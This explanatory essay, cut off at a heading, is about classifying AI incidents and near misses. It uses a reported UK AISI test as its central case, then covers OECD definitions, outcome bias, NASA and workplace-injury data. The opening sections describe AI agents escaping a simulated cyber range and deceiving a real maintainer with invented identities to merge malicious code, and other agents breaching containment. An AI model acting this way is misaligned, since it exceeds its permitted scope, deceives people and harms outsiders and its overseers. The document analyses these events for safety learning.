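# Near Misses and Potential Harm in AI Incident Classification and Safety Standards

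## What are an incident, a near miss and a hazard?

AI incident classification is the practice of deciding which failures of artificial intelligence systems to record, what to call them and how to rate their severity. Governments, companies and volunteer databases do this so that others can learn from the failures and regulators know which ones need a response. Most of their schemes start from harm, which works well enough when an AI system has injured someone or destroyed something. Near misses are harder to classify because they cause little or no harm and are worth recording mainly for the serious harm they could have caused.

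### The British test runs of July 2026

A well-documented example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine evaluation of how well seven models could attack computer networks. In each of 122 runs, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) was given a goal in a simulated network called a cyber range, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of those runs, an agent went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

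In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if one of the project's maintainers approves it. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to get real people to run files they sent them, and planted instructions where other AI tools might read them. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

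AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI qualifies that finding with "to the best of our knowledge" in the technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026), and acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and AISI worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind.

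Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this figure does not estimate how often products on sale misbehave. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, a configuration the public cannot get. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. This may have led agents to try stranger approaches, although some acted the same way with correct instructions.

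The runs were not independent, since later agents used what earlier ones had left, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. AISI's figures imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports a second count. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, or one per 47,000 runs. This result depended heavily on the set-up, because a misconfiguration had left the tests open to the internet when they were supposed to be sealed off. AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted actual intrusions, so the two rates are not comparable. AISI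 says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, though the runs show that it is possible.

### Harm, near harm and what stood in between

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, though some definitions also include near misses. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *hazard* is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In this case, the refused pull request was a near miss, and the combination of open internet access and disabled filters was a hazard from the moment the runs started. AISI had judged that combination acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgment quickly enough.

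A *barrier* is any technical, human or organisational safeguard that can stop an event from becoming a harm. AISI had isolated its test machines from its other systems. That barrier held, but no agent tried to break through it, so this is weak evidence of its strength. The developers' filters were off. AISI's general network monitoring, which was built for other purposes, raised the alarm only after agents had acted. The malicious code stayed out of the project because a person read it.

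*Realised severity* is how bad the harm that occurred was. For the pull request, that was some hours of work for maintainers and for GitHub, and the unpleasantness of being a target of deception. *Potential severity* is how bad the harm could credibly have been, given the circumstances at the time. This is different from the worst outcome anyone can imagine, which is a much less useful measure. For the pull request, potential severity would depend on facts an investigator can look up, such as how many people install the software, how fast an update reaches them and what the code would have done on their machines.

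Potential severity is also distinct from probability. An attack might have had enormous consequences if it had succeeded, but almost no chance of succeeding. Risk is usually defined as a combination of the two. AISI assessed each of the 19 actions for its potential to cause real-world harm, and this assessment was separate from the finding that no harm followed.

A near miss can end without harm because a safeguard worked or because of luck, and the difference affects what to expect next time. Suppose the maintainer had been on holiday and the pull request had sat unread until AISI shut the runs down. There would still have been no harm, but only because of timing, and nothing would have prevented a second attempt a week later. One way to tell a working safeguard from luck is to ask whether the safeguard would still have stopped the event on another day, in another project or with another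 reviewer.

The real case falls in the middle by that test. Code review exists to catch bad code, so the refusal wasn't just luck. But it depended on one person's attention, and AISI concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and the outcome depended on human vigilance. A member of the public who suspected the code followed good practice by opening it in an isolated environment, but nobody had assigned that person to check it.

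The agents may also have failed to complete the challenge partly because they ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This claim comes from a reader's comment beneath the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which is weak, second-hand evidence. If the comment is right, a limit on the length of a run accidentally acted as a partial safeguard.

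### The OECD's five tiers

The most widely discussed official vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They split events first by whether harm occurred. If the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, the event is an AI incident. If it "could plausibly lead to" harm, it is an AI hazard. Four kinds of harm count:

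- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- human rights violations, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which takes in financial and reputational harm to organisations.

Each branch also has more serious tiers. The right-hand column below gives versions of the July case that would fit each tier. All but the first are hypothetical.

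| OECD tier | Condition | A version of the July case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident | An agent submits malicious code and the maintainer refuses it |
| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | The same refusal, where hospitals or power companies run the software |
| Incident | Leads to at least one of the four kinds of harm | The maintainer accepts the code and some users lose data |
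| Serious incident | Leads to death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious breaches of rights | The code destroys the records of many companies |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its own capacity to cope | The code disables services that a region cannot restore by itself |

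Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards, so the July case is a hazard under their definitions. Whether it is a serious hazard depends on who uses the software. Schneier reads the published prompt as showing that the models exploited loopholes without breaking any rules. His argument matters for explaining the behaviour, but it does not affect the OECD classification, which covers ordinary use as well as malfunction.

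The scheme sets no minimum size for harm. If harm is read broadly, the cost of a few hours of clean-up would make the July case an incident, while a narrowly defeated attack on hospital software would remain a hazard. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, and they accept that several smaller events may add up to a serious one.

Their annex on the dimensions of harm treats potential harm in two ways. One row makes "hazard" the lowest step of a severity scale that rises through "incident" to "catastrophe". Another row treats the difference between potential and actual harm as a dimension separate from severity. The first approach puts every near miss at the bottom of the scale, while the second would let an official rate a potential harm as very severe even though it did not occur. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for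 AI incidents*, kept the two core definitions and proposed 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory.

In practice, incidents and hazards have been hard to separate, even on the OECD's own website. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects events from news coverage and attaches an AI-generated explanation of each label, with a warning that the content does not represent the organisation's official views. For the July runs, the explanation in the OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) classifies the event as an AI incident "despite no successful harm" because the agents had directly attempted it. This contradicts the rule on near misses. The entry also merges the AISI case with one involving a model from Meta, which makes the label harder to interpret, but the explanation bases the label on the attempts.

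The monitor's software treated a failed attack as an incident, but in another entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), it described successful intrusions in terms that fit a hazard. The entry's summary records unauthorised access at several companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its explanation nevertheless states that no direct harm has occurred yet and that the event could plausibly lead to some.

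### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, counts near misses as incidents. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The database has a second category, the *issue*, for an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected".

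To count as an incident, something must have happened. McGregor and colleagues give the example of research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool an image-recognition system. This is not an incident, because nobody has yet exploited the weakness. A general warning about deepfakes and online romance is not an incident either, because it describes no specific case. Similarly, a laboratory paper arguing that agents *could* deceive software maintainers would be an issue. Once an agent had tried it on a real maintainer, there was an event to record. An entry is not a finding of fact, because the definition covers "alleged" events and the editors' decision usually depends on whether someone claims that the event meets the criteria.

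The AI Incident Database recorded the July runs as *Incident 1633* (2026). The description states that AISI identified no real-world harm, but the entry's standard sentence on the parties' roles lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as "harmed". Anyone counting harmed groups from that field would get a different answer from someone reading the description. Including near misses in a database is of limited use if its fields record the harm as having happened.

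Researchers have not agreed on whether an incident must cause harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), writing about AI agents, define incidents as events that directly or indirectly cause harm. That definition would exclude the July runs unless their small side effects count as harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that includes near misses, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

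AISI declared a security incident soon after finding the pull request, without waiting for evidence of harm. It has since called the matter "a serious incident" that warrants lasting changes to its testing. Under the OECD's definitions, a serious incident requires something like a death or serious damage to property, but AISI was responding to what its agents had attempted and how narrowly some of the attempts had failed. Should the seriousness of such an event depend on the harm it did or on the harm it could credibly have done, and how much should it matter what prevented that harm?

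## Does small damage show that an event was minor?

### One outcome out of several

A few people lost some hours of work to the refused pull request. If the same code had been sent a week later, a tired reviewer might have approved it. An event like this has a range of possible outcomes, and investigators record the harm from only the one that occurred.

Let H be the amount of harm, e the event, and b the barriers that still stood between the event and the harm. Together, e and b determine a probability distribution for H. Realised severity is a single draw from that distribution. Potential severity is a property of the whole distribution, such as its mean, E[H | e, b], or a high quantile, a level that H rarely exceeds.

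Suppose a certain kind of event has a 95% chance of doing no harm, a 4% chance of doing 10 units of harm and a 1% chance of doing 10,000. The units could be thousands of dollars or hours of lost hospital service. The mean is:

0.95 × 0 + 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.4 units

In 99 cases out of 100, the event does 10 units of harm or none, so anyone who rated it by its damage would put it near the bottom of the scale. Seeing more of these events may not correct the rating. The chance that 50 in a row each do 10 units or less is 0.99^50, or about 60%. An organisation with that record would typically have seen about 20 units of harm in total, so it would estimate the average at 0.4 units per event, about 1/250 of the true average. It would need roughly 300 events to have a 95% chance of seeing the large harm at least once.

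Realised harm is an unbiased measure, because the average over many thousands of independent events would approach 100.4. But a single observation is very noisy when most of the expected harm comes from rare outcomes. In this example, the 1% outcome contributes 100 of the 100.4 units. When an event's possible outcomes are all similar, as with a billing error that overcharges each customer by a few dollars, the damage is a fair guide to how serious the event was.

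The noise can also reverse a ranking. An event that always does 10 units of harm has a tenth of the mean harm of the event in the example, but rating by damage would make it look worse 95% of the time.

The damage an event causes proves that at least that much was possible, even if it was very unlikely beforehand, but small damage doesn't show that worse damage was impossible.

The mean measures risk, while a high quantile comes closer to measuring how bad the harm could credibly have been. However, the quantile depends heavily on the cut-off. In the example, the 95th percentile is zero, the 99th is 10 and the 99.5th is 10,000. A rating scheme that used a quantile would have to specify which one.

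Calculating the mean doesn't require a cut-off, but it does require a probability for the worst outcome, which nobody can observe directly. If the chance of the large harm were 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would fall from 100.4 to 10.4, and informed people could easily disagree by that much about an unfamiliar AI system. It is therefore useful to record realised harm as well, since it is usually much easier to check. That doesn't make it a good estimate of the danger, because even an exact count of zero can be very far from the mean.

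The assessment also depends heavily on which facts the investigator holds fixed. If b includes every detail of the day, the only possible outcome is the one that occurred, so every near miss is harmless by definition. But if b includes almost nothing, nearly any event could end in catastrophe. It is sensible to hold fixed whatever would be the same on another occasion, such as the code, the number of people who install the software and the rule that someone must review each change. The rest can vary, including who is on duty and how carefully they read. Some cases will be borderline, so it helps to record the choice.

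### How much a harmless outcome proves

Harmless outcomes are rarely pure chance, however. Organisations install barriers to prevent harm, so a harmless event is some evidence that the barriers work. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives how much this evidence should raise the estimated probability that they work.

Imagine an investigator who doesn't know whether a barrier is strong or weak and considers the two equally likely. A strong barrier fails 1% of the time and a weak one fails 50% of the time. An event then tests the barrier, and no harm follows. A strong barrier would produce that result 99% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, so:

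P(weak | no harm) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.34

One harmless event therefore lowers the probability that the barrier is weak from 50% to about 34%, and three lower it to about 11%. The chance that the next event gets through the barrier falls from about 26% to 17% after one harmless event and to just under 7% after three. A record of harmless events is somewhat reassuring, but 7% is still several times the failure rate of a strong barrier.

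These numbers favour the critic, because a barrier that fails half the time is easy to detect. The table below adds two harder cases. In one, the weak barrier fails only 5% of the time. In the other, it fails half the time, but luck would have prevented the harm in nine out of ten events whether or not the barrier worked.

| Harmless events in a row | P(weak), weak barrier fails 50% of the time | P(weak), weak barrier fails 5% of the time | P(weak), 50% failure rate but luck prevents harm in 90% of events |
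|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 11% | 47% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% | 38% |
| 50 | about 0% | 11% | 7% |

If the weak barrier fails 5% of the time, the investigator needs about 50 harmless events to be as confident as they were after three in the original example. A 5% failure rate would still be alarming in a safeguard that protects a hospital network.

The last column shows how luck weakens the evidence. When the investigator knows that luck alone prevented the harm, the lack of harm is no evidence about the barrier. In the hypothetical case of the unread pull request, a careful reviewer and a careless one produce the same result, because neither looks at the code. The probability of no harm is the same whether the barrier is strong or weak, so the chance that it is weak stays at 50%, however many times this happens.

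The psychologist Jonathan Baron and the decision researcher John Hershey explain the same principle with playing cards in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Someone who draws from a deck of unknown composition learns something about its proportion of red cards, but they learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting each card back, because they already know the proportion. Likewise, an investigator might learn something from an unread pull request about how often maintainers are away, but they learn nothing about how well maintainers review code.

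A near miss can also be evidence that a system's barriers are weak overall, even if the last one worked as intended, because the event must have got past any earlier ones. Suppose an earlier barrier was equally likely to be strong or weak, with the same failure rates of 1% and 50%. Once an event gets past it, the probability that it was weak rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or 98%. By comparison, the success of the last barrier only lowered the investigator's estimate that it was weak from 50% to 34%. AISI's July runs fit this pattern only in part. They didn't test the developers' filters, which were off, but they did show that the network monitoring was slow.

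The calculation also assumes that the barrier's failure rate stays constant and that the events are independent. Neither assumption is safe with AI agents. The July agents built on one another's work, and an agent that learns from one refusal may be more persuasive next time. If so, the barrier's past successes would make it look stronger than it is.

Much depends on what prevented the harm, but definitions of a near miss differ on this point. In medicine, the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) counts errors that did no harm "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation", which puts luck and safeguards in the same category. Van der Schaaf and Kanse's *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* reserves the term for situations in which an accident could have happened without "timely and effective recovery". Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate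 Risky Decision Making* (2012) restricts it to "chance-dependent good outcomes" and explicitly excludes last-minute heroic rescues.

Tinsley and her colleagues would class a pull request that nobody read as a near miss, but not one that an alert maintainer caught at the last moment. Van der Schaaf and Kanse would do the opposite. A database that uses the National Academies' definition would accept both. Its users could draw conclusions about barriers only if each entry also recorded what had stopped the harm.

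### How people judge decisions that turn out well

Psychologists have studied *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision or an event by how it turned out instead of by the risk at the time. A bad result can reasonably suggest a bad decision, so experiments have to rule out that inference to detect the bias. Baron and Hershey did this by giving people all the relevant information that the decision maker had, including the probabilities, and changing only the outcome.

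In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful version higher 9% of the time. They gave equal ratings in the rest, partly because many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

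Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but the bias was still statistically significant among those seven.

The other four experiments closed off alternative explanations:

- In the second, 41 students also rated how important various arguments for and against each decision were. Good outcomes made the favourable arguments seem more important in some cases but not in others, so a shift of attention explained only part of the bias.
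- In the third, 40 students judged simple gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was no hidden information to suspect. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated winning gambles about 10 points higher than identical losing ones. They even marked people down for turning down a gamble that would have paid off.
- In the fourth, 29 students also predicted how competent the physicians would be in future. Baron and Hershey analysed only the ratings of students who said that the outcome should not count, and good outcomes still raised both the decision ratings and the predictions.
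- In the fifth, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student make choices for them. Each saw only one outcome, so they could not compare matched cases.

In one condition of the fifth experiment, the better decision maker lost. The fellow student chose first from a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix of cards and then from an ordinary deck. Switching was sensible after a loss, which suggested that the mystery deck was poor, but a win gave them some reason to stay. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let this person decide and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

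These were small samples of students, but a much larger study has since supported the main finding. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 participants, after publishing their hypotheses and methods. Each participant saw only one version. On the same seven-point scale, the average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. These effects are larger than in the original, but the two designs differ too much for a direct comparison, and the replication used only one scenario. Neither study included a group who didn't learn the outcome, so neither shows whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

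Most of the students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count. In the newer study by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 participants took that view, and the average answer was well above the midpoint in every group. Those 44 still showed the bias, but many of the others may have judged by results because they thought results should count. Telling them that this is a mistake might not change their minds.

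Outcome bias is also different from *hindsight bias*, in which people who know the result overestimate how likely it was beforehand. After a near miss, hindsight bias would make the harmless ending look inevitable. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two biases independently affect how people evaluate decisions. An incident reviewer who worked from probabilities written down before the event would have some protection from hindsight bias, but Baron and Hershey's participants were given the probabilities and still showed outcome bias.

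### Near misses in the laboratory and at NASA

Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate decisions, not how serious an event had been. Research by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, two management researchers at Georgetown University, is closer to incident classification because it deals directly with near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and avoided failure partly by chance in a third. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one who failed.

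Dillon and Tinsley then found that people who learned of an earlier near miss chose riskier options than those who did not. People felt safer after a near miss but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore concluded that the riskier choices didn't fit well with the reasoning in the Bayes example, where the investigator sensibly lowers the estimate of the danger. They suggest that the feeling and the estimate can differ because the feeling comes from mental association, while people work out probabilities by following rules.

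Their later work found a similar effect in people facing natural hazards. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that information about earlier near misses can lower people's sense of a hazard more than the facts justify. A press release on Newswise gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where the trees stand. The trees were there by chance, and their position is little evidence that the house would escape another slide.

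A near miss can lead to complacency or caution, depending on how people interpret it. Tinsley and her colleagues call a near miss *resilient* when people see it as a disaster that did not occur, and *vulnerable* when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The resilient interpretation led participants to underestimate later dangers and take more risks, while the vulnerable interpretation counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise and for hazards including a hurricane approaching a home and a storm threatening an oil rig.

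A commentary published by AIHA, an association of occupational health specialists, stresses that these are mostly ways of seeing an event rather than kinds of event. It also says the research is "unequivocal" that people are more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. That seems too strong, because changing how people interpret a near miss can reverse the effect.

People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a ten-item questionnaire developed with 298 online respondents. Scores on the scale helped predict how people would respond to a near-miss scenario. Two reviewers could therefore rate the same incident report differently because of their temperaments.

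The wording of the report probably matters too. AISI's remark that the margin between failure and success was narrow encourages the vulnerable interpretation, while a headline finding of "no real-world harm" encourages the resilient one. Both statements can be true, and which one should guide the response depends on what stopped the harm. Feeling reassured is reasonable when a strong barrier stopped it. In these experiments, chance usually did, so they don't show that people are wrong to feel reassured after every near miss.

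Outside the laboratory, Dillon and Tinsley worked with Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University on a study of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Newswise, they concluded that airlines were missing a chance to improve safety by ignoring too many of the less obvious near misses. Madsen notes that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights and that very few of these errors lead to an accident. An airline could easily come to regard most errors as normal when they are so common and so rarely cause accidents.

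The best-known historical case is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing, damaging the heat shield. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had also come off the tank on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes the earlier flights as near misses that NASA came to regard as successes because luck had prevented a disaster each time.

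The safe returns showed that a foam strike would not usually destroy a shuttle. But NASA had not designed the heat shield to withstand such strikes, so the earlier flights had not tested a barrier built for the purpose. The outcome depended largely on the size of the foam and where it hit. If each strike had carried a 1% chance of disaster, 50 safe returns in a row would still have been more likely than not, as in the earlier example.

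According to BYU News, the board that investigated the accident named NASA's safety climate as a primary cause of the agency's failure to recognise foam loss as a near miss, and wrote that NASA had "conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety". *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* starts from a related hypothesis, that a stronger climate for safety helps observers recognise near misses. If that is right, training individual reviewers to resist outcome bias would leave much of the problem unsolved.

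Columbia is a vivid example partly because it ended in disaster. Many recurring faults never do, and people seldom write about them. The case shows how an organisation can misread a series of harmless outcomes, but not how often small events of a given kind precede large ones.

### Blame and seriousness

Many people feel that results should matter in judging those responsible, and some philosophers agree. In a pair of papers in 1976, the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams gave the name *moral luck* to the problem that people's moral standing can seem to depend on something outside their control. Nagel's example is a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. The driver is reckless even if the pavement is empty, but most people blame the driver far more if someone is standing there and is killed, even though the driving is exactly the same.

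Nagel thought this exposed a conflict between two convictions that are hard to give up. We believe people should not be blamed for what they could not control, yet our ordinary moral judgements routinely depend on results. Williams observed that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own will feel a special kind of regret that a bystander would not, and that we would think less of a driver who felt nothing.

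Suppose two laboratories run the same test with the same precautions, and in each test an AI agent submits malicious code to an open-source project. One maintainer approves the code, which destroys the records of several companies, while the other rejects it. How differently should the two laboratories be treated?

Compensation clearly should depend on the harm that actually occurred, because its purpose is to make up for losses. The lucky laboratory may owe something for the maintainer's wasted time, but it can't owe damages for records that still exist. Emergency help should also depend on actual harm, so that it goes to the people who need it.

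Baron and Hershey give two practical reasons for making punishment depend on consequences. First, it is usually difficult to find out what someone knew when they acted, and severe consequences are a clue to how negligent they were. Second, a simple rule that worse results bring heavier penalties may set clearer precedents.

The clue becomes less useful as other evidence improves. If a laboratory keeps full logs of what its agents did and who approved the test settings, a regulator can examine its conduct directly. Even with full logs, the argument about precedents would still apply, and anyone who believes that causing a death in itself makes a person more blameworthy would want different penalties for the two laboratories.

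Dillon and Tinsley argue that when organisations fail to hold managers accountable for near misses, both lose an opportunity to learn. An organisation could hold a manager accountable without punishment by requiring them to explain the event and fix its causes.

None of this affects what prevention requires. Both laboratories have the same open internet connection and disabled filters, so if they change nothing, their next runs carry the same expected harm. Someone who thinks the unlucky laboratory deserves a much heavier penalty still has no reason to repair only that one. Investigators may have learned from the damage that the route to harm works, but that lesson applies equally to the laboratory that escaped damage.

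A potential severity rating describes what an event could have led to, not whether anyone was at fault. A laboratory can take every reasonable precaution and still have an event that could have ended in disaster, and a reckless laboratory may be working with a system that could never do much harm. Finding fault requires a separate inquiry into what people knew and did. If an organisation treated a high rating as a finding of fault, its staff would have a reason to rate their own near misses as minor.

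## Do near misses predict disasters?

Foam strikes came before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, but many faults recur for decades without killing anyone. To decide which near misses need attention, safety managers have to know how often small events of a given kind come before large ones. Since the 1930s, many have relied on a single ratio.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with no injury. People usually draw the three numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird, another insurance researcher, published a version based on about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 events that caused no injury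 or damage.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that Heinrich worked from about 50,000 incidents, but his original data no longer exist in a form others can check. His categories were also vague. Later researchers have found different ratios, and one healthcare study found no fixed ratio.

In *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2010), the safety consultant Thomas Krause separates two claims that people draw from the triangle. The descriptive claim is that more severe injuries are rarer, and the predictive claim is that reducing minor injuries reduces serious ones in proportion. The descriptive claim is hardly controversial, but it doesn't imply the predictive one. For example, a warehouse might have hundreds of cut fingers for every fatal forklift accident, but thicker gloves would only prevent the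 cuts.

US national figures are evidence against a fixed ratio of non-fatal injuries to deaths. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, reports that the rate of recordable non-fatal injuries fell by 51% over 15 years while the fatality rate fell by 25.5%. Part of the gap could come from companies recording fewer minor injuries, which are much easier to leave out than deaths.

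### What 13 years of mining data show

Industry-wide figures can't show whether the workplaces with many small events are the ones where people later die. Yorio and Moore tested this with records that US mines must file with the Mine Safety and Health Administration. They followed 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 and tested whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next year. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

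They measured the relationship with odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1.08 means that each extra event in the previous year multiplies the odds of a fatal year by 1.08.

| Each extra event in the previous year | Odds ratio, considered alone | Odds ratio, adjusted for hours worked and the other categories |
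|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every category predicted deaths when considered alone. Much of that was due to mine size, because a mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for size, the two middle categories barely predicted the next year's deaths. Near misses still had a small effect, with each extra one multiplying the odds of a death by about 1.02, so ten would raise the odds by about 22%.

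The reporting rule is the most likely reason that events with no injury predict deaths better than injuries that keep people off work. Mines don't have to report minor events such as stumbles, but they must report unplanned explosions, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment, even if no one is hurt. The reported near misses are therefore events that regulators had already identified as potentially fatal. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that 73% of them were roof falls, and suggests that injuries in the middle categories may share fewer causes with fatal accidents.

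Mines also had a higher rate of reportable near misses in the year before a death, averaging 1.21 per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 0.18 at other times. The relative difference was much smaller for injuries with lost days, at 3.62 compared with 1.70.

However, roof falls caused only about 9% of the deaths, so most of the near misses were not the same kind of accident as the fatal ones that followed. They may have indicated that a mine was badly run, or only that it was underground. The adjusted model controlled for hours worked but not for the type of mine, and more than two-thirds of the mines in the sample produced stone, sand or gravel, mostly at the surface.

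The study also doesn't support a fixed ratio. Moore and colleagues calculate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one permanently disabling injury, apparently by dividing one percentage by the other. But odds ratios multiply, so the unadjusted model implies about 25 near misses and the adjusted model about 16. The shape of the triangle also depended on the categories. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total days lost, the effect rose steadily with severity, and mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal year after adjusting for hours. However, they had tried several groupings before choosing the cut-offs, which tends to make a pattern look cleaner than it is.

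None of this tests whether *preventing* near misses prevents deaths. A mine that prevented roof falls would probably save lives, but its data would look just as good if it only stopped reporting them.

### The fifth that could have been grave

Krause and the ASSP article describe research to identify which minor events mattered. Seven multinational companies took part, in industries ranging from oil and mining to shipping and grain. The researchers collected 1,028 descriptions of injuries and near misses. They classed an event as having serious-injury potential if it had caused a death or a life-threatening or life-altering injury, or could realistically do so if repeated.

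On average, 21% of reported cases met that test. The share of non-serious injuries with serious potential ranged from 10% to 36% across companies. The ASSP article compares two broken feet, one from stepping on a rock in a car park and the other from being run over by a forklift. The two injuries look identical in an injury log, but only the forklift accident could easily have killed someone.

Suppose a company has 100 minor injuries a year, 21 of which have the potential to be serious. If it prevents 50 of the other 79, its injury rate halves but its risk of a death barely changes. Managers could see this by counting only the injuries with serious potential, which would still number 21.

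The researchers also compared the causes of 55 events with serious potential and 35 without it. Failures in life-saving rules and programmes, such as those for working at height, accounted for 42% of the serious group and none of the rest. Some of this difference is circular, because these rules cover dangerous types of work and the raters presumably judged potential partly by the type of work. A statistical model built on 457 cases classified events correctly 78% of the time, but about 70% of those cases belonged to the serious group, so always guessing "serious" would have been nearly as accurate.

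Raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which suggests that people can rate potential severity consistently. That doesn't show the ratings were accurate, and the researchers did not follow the companies to see whether high-potential events came before deaths. BST, the consultancy behind the study, also advised companies on preventing serious injuries. The figure of a fifth is best read as evidence that dangerous events are a minority and that their share varies a lot, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI incidents.

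The study deliberately excluded fires, explosions and accidents that killed several people, the events about which low injury rates have misled companies most badly.

### Texas City

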